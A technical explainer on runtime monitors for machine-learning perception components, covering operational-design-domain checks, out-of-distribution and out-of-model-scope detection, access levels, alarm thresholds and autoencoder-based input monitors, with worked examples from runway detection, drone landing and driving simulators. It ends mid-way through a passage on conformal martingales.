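# Runtime monitors for machine learning components and what they need to know about the models they watch

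## What is a runtime monitor, and what can it know about the model it watches?

A runtime monitor observes a learned component in operation and accepts its outputs, rejects them, or raises an alarm. A learned component is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from a trained model. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the language model behind a help desk. Engineers test these components before release, but no test set covers everything that a camera on a public road will record, so the monitor is meant to catch errors that testing missed.

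Runtime monitoring is older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. A conventional monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. For images, engineers use a neural network because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values make a pedestrian. For the same reason, a monitor for a learned component usually has to learn from examples what normal operation looks like. Those examples often belong to the company that trained the model, which may not share them.

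### A network that looks for the runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. A landing system can then work out the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. They further trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The network draws a box around the runway and gives it a confidence score. It made an error on about one in five new images.

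Three monitors work in series around this network. The first runs before the network and looks for departures from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. It checks that the aircraft's position and attitude, which GPS and inertial sensors would supply in flight, lie inside the approach cone for which the engineers designed the system. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side. The second looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and edge content, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The third looks for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which this particular network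 is wrong. It reads the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each detection, and checks whether they fall within ranges that correct detections produced on the training images.

None of the three compares the network's box with the true outline of the runway, because the true outline exists only for images that someone has labelled beforehand. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, treat this as the main difference from ordinary software monitoring, where a program can often read the true state of the system. They list four indirect ways to catch a perception error:

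- redundancy, such as a second sensor;
- domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion;
- consistency over time, since a lorry should not vanish for a single frame;
- inspection of the network's own decision process, the only one of the four that is peculiar to neural networks.

A second landing system, in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), relies on domain knowledge. Its network predicts the positions of the runway's corners, and the monitor computes how badly those points fit together geometrically, which doesn't require the true positions. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) note in *UQLM*, a software package for detecting false statements by language models, that users of these models also typically have no correct answer available when the model generates its response.

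The lack of labels also limits what any monitor can detect. Sun and Lampert (2018) observe in *KS(conf)* that a test without labels can detect only changes in the inputs. A monitor might notice if an airport repainted its markings, because the images would change. But if a regulator changed what an existing marking means, the correct answers would change while the images stayed the same, and a monitor that sees only images and outputs could not detect the change.

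### Why the confidence score is not enough

Most classifiers already return a number that looks like an alarm signal. The softmax function turns logits into confidence scores by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The scores for the known classes add up to one, which leaves no share for unfamiliar inputs unless the designer adds a "none of these" class. The scores depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a confidence of 73 percent, a difference of 3 gives 95 percent, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

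*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of network almost always gives one logit a large lead over the others when the input is far from the training data. A ReLU unit leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, each logit changes linearly with distance, and the gap between the largest and the rest almost always widens. This result assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which pixel values cannot, but networks can also be overconfident within the normal pixel range. Cheng and his co-authors trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it assigned a probability between 0.95 and 1 to some digit. Sun and Lampert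 show a network that labels a completely black image "web site" and random noise "tennis ball". The same network labels a ski correctly when the picture is upright but labels it a shovel when the picture is upside down, as could happen if the camera were mounted incorrectly.

### After the alarm

When a monitor rejects an output, the larger system needs something to replace it. The most straightforward option is a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect component. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is hard to build for vision, since the simpler controller would also need to know where the pedestrians are. In practice, many designs brake or hand control to a human. But an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. Some faults allow milder responses, such as switching to a backup sensor when a camera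 breaks, or removing haze from a foggy image before running the network again. The operator can also store the rejected inputs, label them later and retrain the model, which doesn't help with the current input but may help with later ones.

Time limits all of these. Cheng and colleagues take a car whose perception runs at ten images per second. At 30 metres per second the car travels 3 metres between images, so if a monitor waits for five suspicious images in a row, the car travels 15 metres before braking begins. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, therefore asks the designer to state, for each condition being monitored, the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The framework also recognises that the monitor itself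 can fail, through stale information, wrong thresholds, an interrupted service or too many alerts.

### Where a monitor looks, and what its designer needs

Ferreira and colleagues compare four places where a monitor can take its readings: the model's input, its internal layers, its output, and sensors that the model does not use. Input monitors are independent of the model, which makes them easy to develop separately but also means they have trouble predicting where that particular model will fail. The internal layers carry information about how the model has interpreted an input, but it is hard to choose which layer to monitor, and published results vary too much to provide settled guidance. Outputs are easy to read and are what the rest of the system acts on, though they hold less detail. A separate sensor such as a lidar gives strong evidence about shapes and distances but little about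 whether an object is a dog or a fox.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), input and output monitoring have advanced substantially, but monitoring internal features remains a critical gap. The third runway monitor illustrates this gap, since it reads only the last layer before the output.

The monitor a designer can build at each place depends on what the designer has available. The table separates what is used once, to build the monitor, from what the monitor must receive each time the model runs.

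| Kind of knowledge | Use when building the monitor | Use on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, or statistics of them | Show what normal inputs, activations or scores look like | Usually none, once the monitor holds a summary |
| Architecture and weights | Allow a choice of layers, or retraining with a built-in option to reject | Needed by methods that compute gradients or run altered copies of the model |
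| Activations | Give the typical values for correct outputs | Needed by monitors of internal layers |
| Logits | Give the typical raw scores | Needed by monitors that score or bound them |
| Confidence scores | Serve to set a threshold | Needed by monitors that apply the threshold |
| Final answers only | Show the usual sizes, positions and sequences of answers | Needed, sometimes as several answers to one question |
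| Specified operating conditions | Supply the rules | Only the readings to compare with the rules, such as position or weather |
| Labelled local data | Serve to set thresholds and count errors on site | None |
| Notice of version changes | Tells the designer when to rebuild | None for a single input, but needed for as long as the system runs |

Building the second runway monitor took thousands of training images, but running it takes only the incoming image and eight numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of four properties. A supplier unwilling to release its images could still release those numbers. The third monitor's builder needs labelled images to identify the correct detections, and the finished monitor needs the logits of every detection for as long as the aircraft flies. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), whose method is an ancestor of the third monitor,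 says that a designer would typically use the training set to build the monitor but doesn't have to. The method does need a labelled dataset and the output of the watched layers.

Operating conditions are useful only to the extent that someone can measure them. The specification for the runway network requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset contains no weather information, so the first monitor checks the approach cone but not the weather.

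The table includes version changes because a monitor is fitted to one model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Changing a network's weights will probably change its scope, and with it the ideal monitor. If a supplier replaces the model, the buyer may therefore be running a monitor fitted to the old one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a study of how to investigate AI systems after an incident, describes silent updates by providers as an obstacle to reproducing what a system did. It lists model-version attestation, meaning proof of which version produced an output, among the unsolved problems.

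### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Engineers describe much of this with three labels from software testing. With black-box access, the monitor receives the model's inputs and final outputs, with or without confidence scores. Grey-box access adds internal values such as activations or logits, but doesn't allow changes to the model. White-box access gives the monitor's designer the weights and gradients, and lets them alter or retrain the model.

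These definitions are close to those of Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and to those of Dario and colleagues, who let a grey-box monitor observe any input, state or output but modify nothing. Writers on language models often define the categories differently. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, count token probabilities (the model's probability for each piece of text it generates) and logits as grey-box, and methods that read the hidden layers as white-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two categories and counts token probabilities as white-box, as does the software of Bouchard and colleagues. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but sees nothing inside the model.

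The disagreement can mislead a buyer, who may read that a method is "white-box" and conclude that it is useless with a closed model. As Bouchard and colleagues use the term, a white-box method needs only an interface that returns token probabilities, which some commercial services offer. In the scheme of Kang and colleagues, the term implies that the user must host the model. It is safer to check which signals a method uses than to rely on the label.

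The three labels also don't specify who has the training data. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a system was developed and deployed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates access to the model from information about it, such as its training data and deployment set-up. This separation makes sense for monitoring too, because anyone can download an open-weight model and have complete white-box access without seeing an example from its training set. A supplier can also publish statistics about its data while keeping the model behind an interface.

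Sun and Lampert stated the buyer's side of the problem early. Training a network takes expertise and computing power, they argued, so most users take a pretrained one and treat it as a black box. From this they derived four conditions that a practical test must meet:

- *Universal*: the same procedure works for different network architectures.
- *Pretrained-ready*: it works on finished networks and requires no special steps during training.
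- *Black-box ready*: it requires no knowledge of the network's internals, such as its depth or weight matrices.
- *Nonparametric*: it requires no advance knowledge of how the data might change.

Sun and Lampert's own test, KS(conf), compares recent confidence scores with a recorded set. It meets the third condition only because they count confidence scores as part of the output. They considered these scores available in most applications, which was reasonable for the image classifiers of 2018 but is less so for a product that returns only an answer. The four conditions also do not cover reference data. For KS(conf), the system records its reference scores at the installation site while a human expert makes sure that conditions are normal, and it does not use the training data.

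### False alarms, missed errors and thresholds

Most monitors compute a score for each input or output and reject it when the score passes a threshold. A monitor can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output, or miss an error by accepting a wrong one. Guérin and colleagues point out that false alarms make the system less available and missed errors make it less safe.

Suppose the runway network processes 100 images and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The monitor rejects 12 of the wrong outputs and 4 of the correct ones. Its false-alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent, and it misses 8 of the 20 errors, or 40 percent. Dario and colleagues instead divide by all 100 images, which gives a safety gain of 0.12 (errors caught), a residual hazard of 0.08 (errors missed) and an availability cost of 0.04 (correct outputs lost). The two sets of rates are not comparable because their denominators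 differ.

The definition of an error is partly a choice. A predicted runway box never matches the true box to the pixel, so Dario and colleagues accept it if the area the two boxes share is at least 0.7 of the total area they cover. Many applications use a threshold of 0.5, which would have resulted in fewer network errors for the monitor to find.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. For example, a monitor might give two wrong outputs alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 catches one error and causes no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both errors but also rejects one correct output. Researchers compare monitors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly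 chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. In the example, the error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. Another common measure, TPR@95TNR, is the share of errors caught when the threshold lets 95 percent of correct outputs through. It is 60 percent for the monitor with 100 images.

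A working system also needs a threshold, which a good AUROC does not provide. Designers often have only examples of normal operation when they fit the monitor, so they can choose the false-alarm rate on their reference data, for instance by rejecting the most extreme 1 percent of values, but they only learn later how many errors the monitor misses. That false-alarm rate holds only while new inputs resemble the reference data. On runways absent from the training set, the second runway monitor needlessly rejected 15 percent of all images.

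When errors are rarer, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are genuine. Suppose the network erred on one image in 1,000, and the monitor still caught 60 percent of errors and rejected 5 percent of correct outputs. Over 100,000 images, it would catch 60 of the 100 errors and reject 4,995 correct outputs, so about one alarm in 84 would be genuine. At ten images per second, a false alarm would come every two seconds on average. Sun and Lampert write that users typically ignore the alarms from a test like that or switch it off.

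## Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for the model's errors?

The error rates in the runway example depend on whether the network was right. Researchers often use a different score, which doesn't depend on the network's answers. They train a network on one collection of images, mix its test images with images from another collection, and count how often the monitor flags the foreign ones. The two scores can differ because networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, so researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect.

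### Three possible targets

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may not have learned it if only a few training images show it. The detector may also have failed to learn some other sign because of the training settings the engineers chose. Hodge and colleagues call all of these cases "out-of-distribution", whereas other researchers distinguish ODD violations, OOD inputs and OMS inputs.

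Guérin and colleagues define the last two formally. Let *f* be the network, *x* an input and Ω(*x*) the correct answer for that input. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The ideal OMS monitor accepts (0) everything inside the scope and rejects (1) everything else:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

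The ideal OOD monitor, written $m^*$, uses $D_{ID}$, the set of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, in place of $D_f$. It has no subscript *f* because it depends on the task and the training set, not on which network is trained on them. An ideal ODD monitor instead uses the set of inputs that comply with the specification.

| Target | What the ideal monitor accepts | Knowledge that defines the target | Change that moves the target |
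|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violations | Inputs recorded under the specified conditions | The specification | A revised specification |
| OOD inputs | Inputs from the distribution of the training data | The training data | New training data |
| OMS inputs | Inputs on which this model is correct | The particular model and the correct answers | Almost any change to the model |

The last row shows why a monitor fitted to one model may not suit its successor, even a better one. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 images right, its successor gets 95 right, and only two images are ones that both get wrong. The ideal monitor for the old network would reject eight of the new network's correct answers and miss three of its five errors. A real monitor also uses limits on the old network's activations or logits, and retraining changes what those limits should be. The ideal OOD monitor would still work after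 retraining on the same data, but if the supplier added data, some previously unfamiliar inputs would become familiar.

Training data need not match the specification either. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset, or 64 percent, were inside the approach cone, and they discarded the others before training. If they had kept them, an OOD monitor could have classified an image taken from well outside the cone as familiar even though it violated the ODD. To avoid such overlaps, they define an OOD threat as an input that lies inside the ODD but outside the training distribution.

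### Where does unfamiliar begin?

An OOD monitor needs a boundary around the training distribution, but researchers haven't agreed on how to draw one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, leaves the definition of "distribution" to the application. Most of the work it covers is on detecting new classes, such as a picture of a frog given to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Some researchers also look for covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the conditions change, for instance from day to night.

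Inputs from new classes are fairly clearly out-of-distribution (OOD), but covariate shift is a matter of degree. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a network that classifies small photographs. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent on the original images, 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 percent at 3 and 37.9 percent at 4. There is no obvious point on this scale where the images become OOD. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

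One could define a set of images as OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition clear but point out that it depends on the network and applies only to sets, so a monitor cannot use it to decide whether to reject a single image. They prefer the OMS target because anyone with labelled test images can compare the network's answers with the labels. This comparison is mostly unambiguous for classifiers, but for the runway network someone still has to choose how closely the predicted box must match the true one to count as correct.

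### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues then examined how safe a system would be with perfect OOD detection. They had put the test sets together themselves, so they knew which images were familiar and could write down a perfect detector's decisions without building one. They compared those decisions with the network's errors.

The familiar images came from three standard datasets. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. The experiment paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images, 27 in all. Of each nine, three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. The experiment used two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet.

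In the 18 runs with new classes, the perfect OOD detector's median recall, meaning the share of the network's errors that it rejected, was below 0.93. New classes ought to suit an OOD detector best, because the network has no label for them and is always wrong, so every rejection is justified. Recall was worse for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct outputs.

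All the missed errors were on familiar inputs, and all the false alarms were correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Based on the brightness figures, the network would make 63 errors on 1,000 original images and 448 on 1,000 images at a brightness factor of 3. If the brightened images count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would reject all of them, catching 448 of the 511 errors (88 percent) but also discarding 552 correct answers.

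That 88 percent depends heavily on the even mix. If only 100 of 10,000 images were this bright, the network would make about 624 errors on ordinary images and 45 on bright ones, and the perfect detector would catch 7 percent of the total. A recall of 0.93 from a test with many foreign images therefore does not carry over to a camera that mostly records ordinary scenes. In such a system, most errors may well be on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector accepts by design.

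Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and include unfamiliar inputs in the tests. They found that OOD scores did not reliably show which of six real monitors caught errors best. Their argument concerns evaluation and does not require new kinds of monitor. OOD and OMS methods both typically learn what is normal from the training data and reject whatever departs from it, so an existing OOD method can often serve as an OMS monitor without modification.

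### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

Designers often cannot anticipate what an anomaly will look like. Hodge and colleagues note that a boundary drawn around familiar data can catch anomalies without prior knowledge of them. This is an advantage over monitors trained on known failures, but OMS monitors can share it. The ones Guérin and colleagues tested also learned without examples of failure. An input-only OOD monitor does not need labels or access to the model. The runway monitor that measures image properties such as brightness needed neither, whereas the one that reads logits needed both.

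More fundamentally, an engineer who has to justify a system's safety may see an OOD monitor's rejection of a correct answer as a precaution, whereas Guérin and colleagues count it simply as a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only within the conditions for which engineers made them. If the network is right about an image unlike any in its training or test data, the engineers had no evidence beforehand that it would be, and it may be wrong about the next such image.

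Dario and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this precaution. They degraded their 2,212 runway test images with brightening, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels of severity. Under the heaviest noise, the network made an error on 82 percent of images. The input monitor rejected all of those images, while the monitor that reads logits caught only about one error in 17. A monitor that depends on the network's own computations can fail along with the network, which is a good reason to have another that doesn't depend on them.

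But the input monitor also rejected many correct outputs. Under the lightest noise, the network was wrong on 32 percent of images, and the input monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting practically every image, including the 68 percent that the network had handled correctly. Under one of the blurs at medium severity, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors, no better than the logit monitor, presumably because that blur has little effect on the four properties the input monitor measures. On the undegraded test images, the two monitors caught almost the same number of errors, but the input monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs.

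Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate on degraded images because such images are relatively rare in practice. Their fog results suggest another reason to accept it. In the heaviest fog, the input monitor rejected 95 percent of images, and the network had been right on most of them. But the specification for the runway network excludes fog, so the system should not have been relying on the network. The ODD monitor had no weather data, so only the input monitor enforced this part of the specification.

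EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also asks for this kind of monitoring in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning applications. One objective is that a system should be able to check that its inputs stay within the ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A range check on the distance to the runway is ordinary ODD monitoring, whereas a check on the distribution of inputs is close to OOD monitoring. The paper also asks for checks that the outputs stay within the specified performance limits and that confidence in them is high enough, so it doesn't support monitoring only for unfamiliar inputs. The paper describes itself as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, and EASA has since proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

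The two positions can be reconciled, because a designer can reject unfamiliar inputs as a precaution and still judge the complete system by the errors it lets through and the correct outputs it discards. Guérin and colleagues point out that it is a mistake to treat a good OOD score as evidence that few errors remain.

### What should count as an OOD monitor?

Many methods with "OOD" in their name raise an alarm when the network's activations or logits look unusual, without examining the input directly. Dario and colleagues propose to reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the inputs and any data recorded with them, and to call everything that reads the network's internal values or outputs an OMS monitor. They reason that an unusual activation can mean either that the input is strange or that the network misinterpreted a normal one, and the alarm alone is not enough to tell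 which. The narrower definition also helps buyers, because a monitor that meets it can run without any access to the model.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Unlike Guérin and colleagues, they accept OOD detection as a goal, but they argue that a classifier's activations and logits are the wrong means of achieving it. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily, and a standard detector based on distances between activations achieved an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. With larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. Even this classifier could not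 separate the two cleanly on the harder datasets.

These failures matter for OMS detection too, because any label the network gives to a dog is wrong. Li and colleagues also object that detectors based on logits flag familiar but ambiguous images, but this objection has less force when the goal is to catch errors. Flagging these images is a mistake in OOD detection, but a network is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous image, so an OMS monitor may be right to reject it. Monitoring only the inputs doesn't guarantee success either, since they also find fundamental limitations in models that learn the distribution of the inputs.

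The narrower usage has not become standard. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a November 2026 tutorial, defines OOD by the model's training set but allows a detector to use the model's intermediate features as well as the input.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a second landing-system study from 2026, uses the terms differently again. It places OOD detection at the network's output, for example by comparing the predictions of several models. It calls an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its predictions normally rely on. An image might satisfy the operating conditions and produce a confident prediction even though the network has not detected the runway's edges or markings.

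To build such a monitor, the researchers broke the network's activations down into 512 recurring features. They compared how often each feature appeared in images from two simulators and two satellite-image sources. A feature that appeared at a steady rate across all four probably related to runways, and one concentrated in a single source probably reflected that source's colours or textures. They then fitted a simple classifier that accepts an image only if enough of certain features are present. It used 34 of the 512 features, most of them steady across the sources. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in distinguishing image crops that contained a runway from crops that left out all four runway corners.

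This is different from finding the network's errors. A crop without the runway's corners makes the task impossible, but Guérin and colleagues also count an image as out of scope if the runway is in plain view and the network misplaces a corner. On test images that did contain a runway, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because a minority of images had much larger errors. The experiment does not show whether the monitor would reject those images. The researchers also did not test whether the same features would reappear after retraining, so a builder might have to repeat the analysis each time the supplier updates the network.

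## How can a monitor check inputs against the training data?

The designer of an input monitor has to decide which inputs are normal. The specification gives the limits for a quantity such as an aircraft's altitude, but designers usually learn the limits for the content of an image from the training images, using anything from four numbers per image to a second neural network.

### Rules from the specification

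Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone to stand in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network searches for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The monitor compares the drone's flight data with four rules:

- The altitude is between 20 and 50 metres, since people cover fewer pixels when seen from higher up.
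- The speed is at most 10 metres per second, since faster flight can blur the image.
- The camera is tilted by at most 10 degrees, since the angle changes how people look.
- The position is inside a geofence (a virtual boundary) on the airfield, where the background is uniform.

The drone may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. At 80 metres it is within its own limits but outside the network's, so the monitor should reject any output from the network.

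A monitor can check these rules without the training data, but Torens and colleagues used their training images, together with engineering judgement, to choose the limits. A buyer writing such rules for a supplier's model would need to know which altitudes the training images cover. The limits may also depend on one another, which EASA's definition of the ODD allows for. For instance, the same speed blurs an image more at low altitude, so a designer might permit 10 metres per second at an altitude of 50 metres but not at 20.

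Rules cannot cover conditions that no sensor measures, and they fail if the readings are wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the approach-cone rules caught 4.6 of the network's 20 or so errors per 100 undegraded images and rejected 15.9 correct outputs. The rejected images did violate the specification, so rejecting them was arguably right. But more than three quarters of the errors came from images taken inside the approach cone.

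### Simple image properties

Dario and colleagues took the idea for their second monitor, which checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content, from the drone project. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property:

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

The constant $B(a,b)$ makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The designer fits *a* and *b* to the training images, then finds the cutoffs that exclude the most extreme images, for example 1 percent at each end. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the best fit is *a* = *b* = 2. Then 1 percent of images fall below 0.059 and 1 percent above 0.941, so the monitor accepts an image with a brightness of 0.90 and rejects one with 0.95.

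A monitor that checks four properties of each image, with two limits per property, should reject at most 8 percent of images that resemble the training set. It rejected 19 percent of the runway test images. Those images showed new runways, and some were taken from outside the approach cone.

Torens and colleagues also set fixed limits on the same four properties, which requires no training data. These limits can remove very dark or very blurred images, but they don't reflect the data the particular network was trained on.

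Four numbers leave out most of what is in an image. Turning a picture upside down changes none of them but can completely change a network's answer. The monitor also checks each property separately, so it accepts an image that is both unusually dark and unusually colourful if neither value is extreme on its own. Dario and colleagues chose the method for its simplicity and note that detecting new content, rather than new lighting, requires methods that can interpret the image.

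Per 100 images, the rules and the image properties together caught 7.4 of the 20 errors and rejected 27.5 correct outputs. The remaining errors, almost 13, were on images from inside the approach cone with ordinary values for all four properties.

### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. If it was trained only on images of sunny roads, it should rebuild a sunny road well and a snowy one badly, so a monitor can use the size of the error as an alarm score. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor built on this principle. It reads images from a car's front camera and uses no information from the network that steers the car.

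For an image *x* with width *W*, height *H* and *C* colour channels, and its reconstruction *x′*, the error is the average squared difference between their pixel values:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

SelfOracle computes this error for every training image and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the results. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and sets the threshold at the value that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability ε:

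$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here *F* is the cumulative distribution, the share of errors at or below a given value. In one fit, the shape parameter was 15 and the rate parameter 392, giving an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for ε = 5 percent and 0.065 for ε = 1 percent. Since one odd frame rarely affects how a car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few frames before comparing them with the threshold.

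Stocco and Calzana tested it in a driving simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. Each network drove each track in normal conditions and in seven altered ones, which combined rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night, for a total of 72 simulations. A given image has no single correct steering angle, so they counted crashes and departures from the road instead of wrong outputs. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash or departure.

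The best results came from a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer and from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. These are the VAE's results:

| Chosen ε | Events predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

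The paper's introduction pairs the 77 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but the detailed results show that the two figures come from different thresholds. In normal conditions, the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen rate. In altered conditions, it was more than twice the chosen rate at one threshold and five times the chosen rate at the other, because the monitor also reacted to weather that the car was handling. For comparison, Stocco and Calzana reimplemented an earlier input check, DeepRoad. In altered conditions, it predicted 33 percent of the events, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7 percent. SelfOracle has since become a baseline for monitors that use the steering network's internal values.

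The results depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder. One built from convolutional layers, which are standard for images, predicted under 4 percent of the events at either threshold. Stocco and Calzana also caution against overinterpreting the early warnings. Performance hardly fell when they required an alarm six seconds ahead, but they attribute this partly to the tracks, where the bad weather built up gradually and was present long before most crashes.

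Even a well-chosen autoencoder may reconstruct an input unlike any in its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data. For example, if every training example consists of two nearly equal readings between 0 and 1, and the code has room for one number, a linear autoencoder learns to replace both readings with their average. It turns (0.4, 0.6) into (0.5, 0.5), a small error, but it returns (100, 100) unchanged, with zero error, although these readings are a hundred times larger than any in the training data. Bouman and Heskes found related failures in non-linear autoencoders, on both tabular data and real images.

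Autoencoders also raise false alarms. Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that variational autoencoders have trouble with fine detail, much of which may not affect the monitored model. One remedy is to give more weight to errors in the parts of the image that influence the model's output. Finding those parts requires information from the model, so the monitor is no longer independent of it.

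### From scores to statistical evidence

A reconstruction error has no natural scale, and SelfOracle's threshold depends on how well the gamma curve fits. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid fitting a curve. They keep some normal images out of the autoencoder's training and record their errors. These images form the calibration set. A new image's conformal p-value is the share of calibration errors at least as large as its own:

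$$p = \frac{\text{number of calibration errors} \geq \text{new error}}{\text{number of calibration errors}}$$

The calibration set had 2,040 images. If 102 of them have an error at least as large as the new image's, then *p* = 0.05. For images like those in the calibration set, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an occasional small one means little, but many small ones together suggest that something has changed.

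To combine p-values, the detector uses a martingale, which one can picture as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the inputs have changed. The gambler starts with 1 and multiplies this wealth by $\lambda p^{\lambda-1}$ after each p-value, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how aggressive the bet is. The bet is fair, since the average of this factor over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1:

$$\int_0^1 \lambda p^{\lambda-1}\,dp = 1$$

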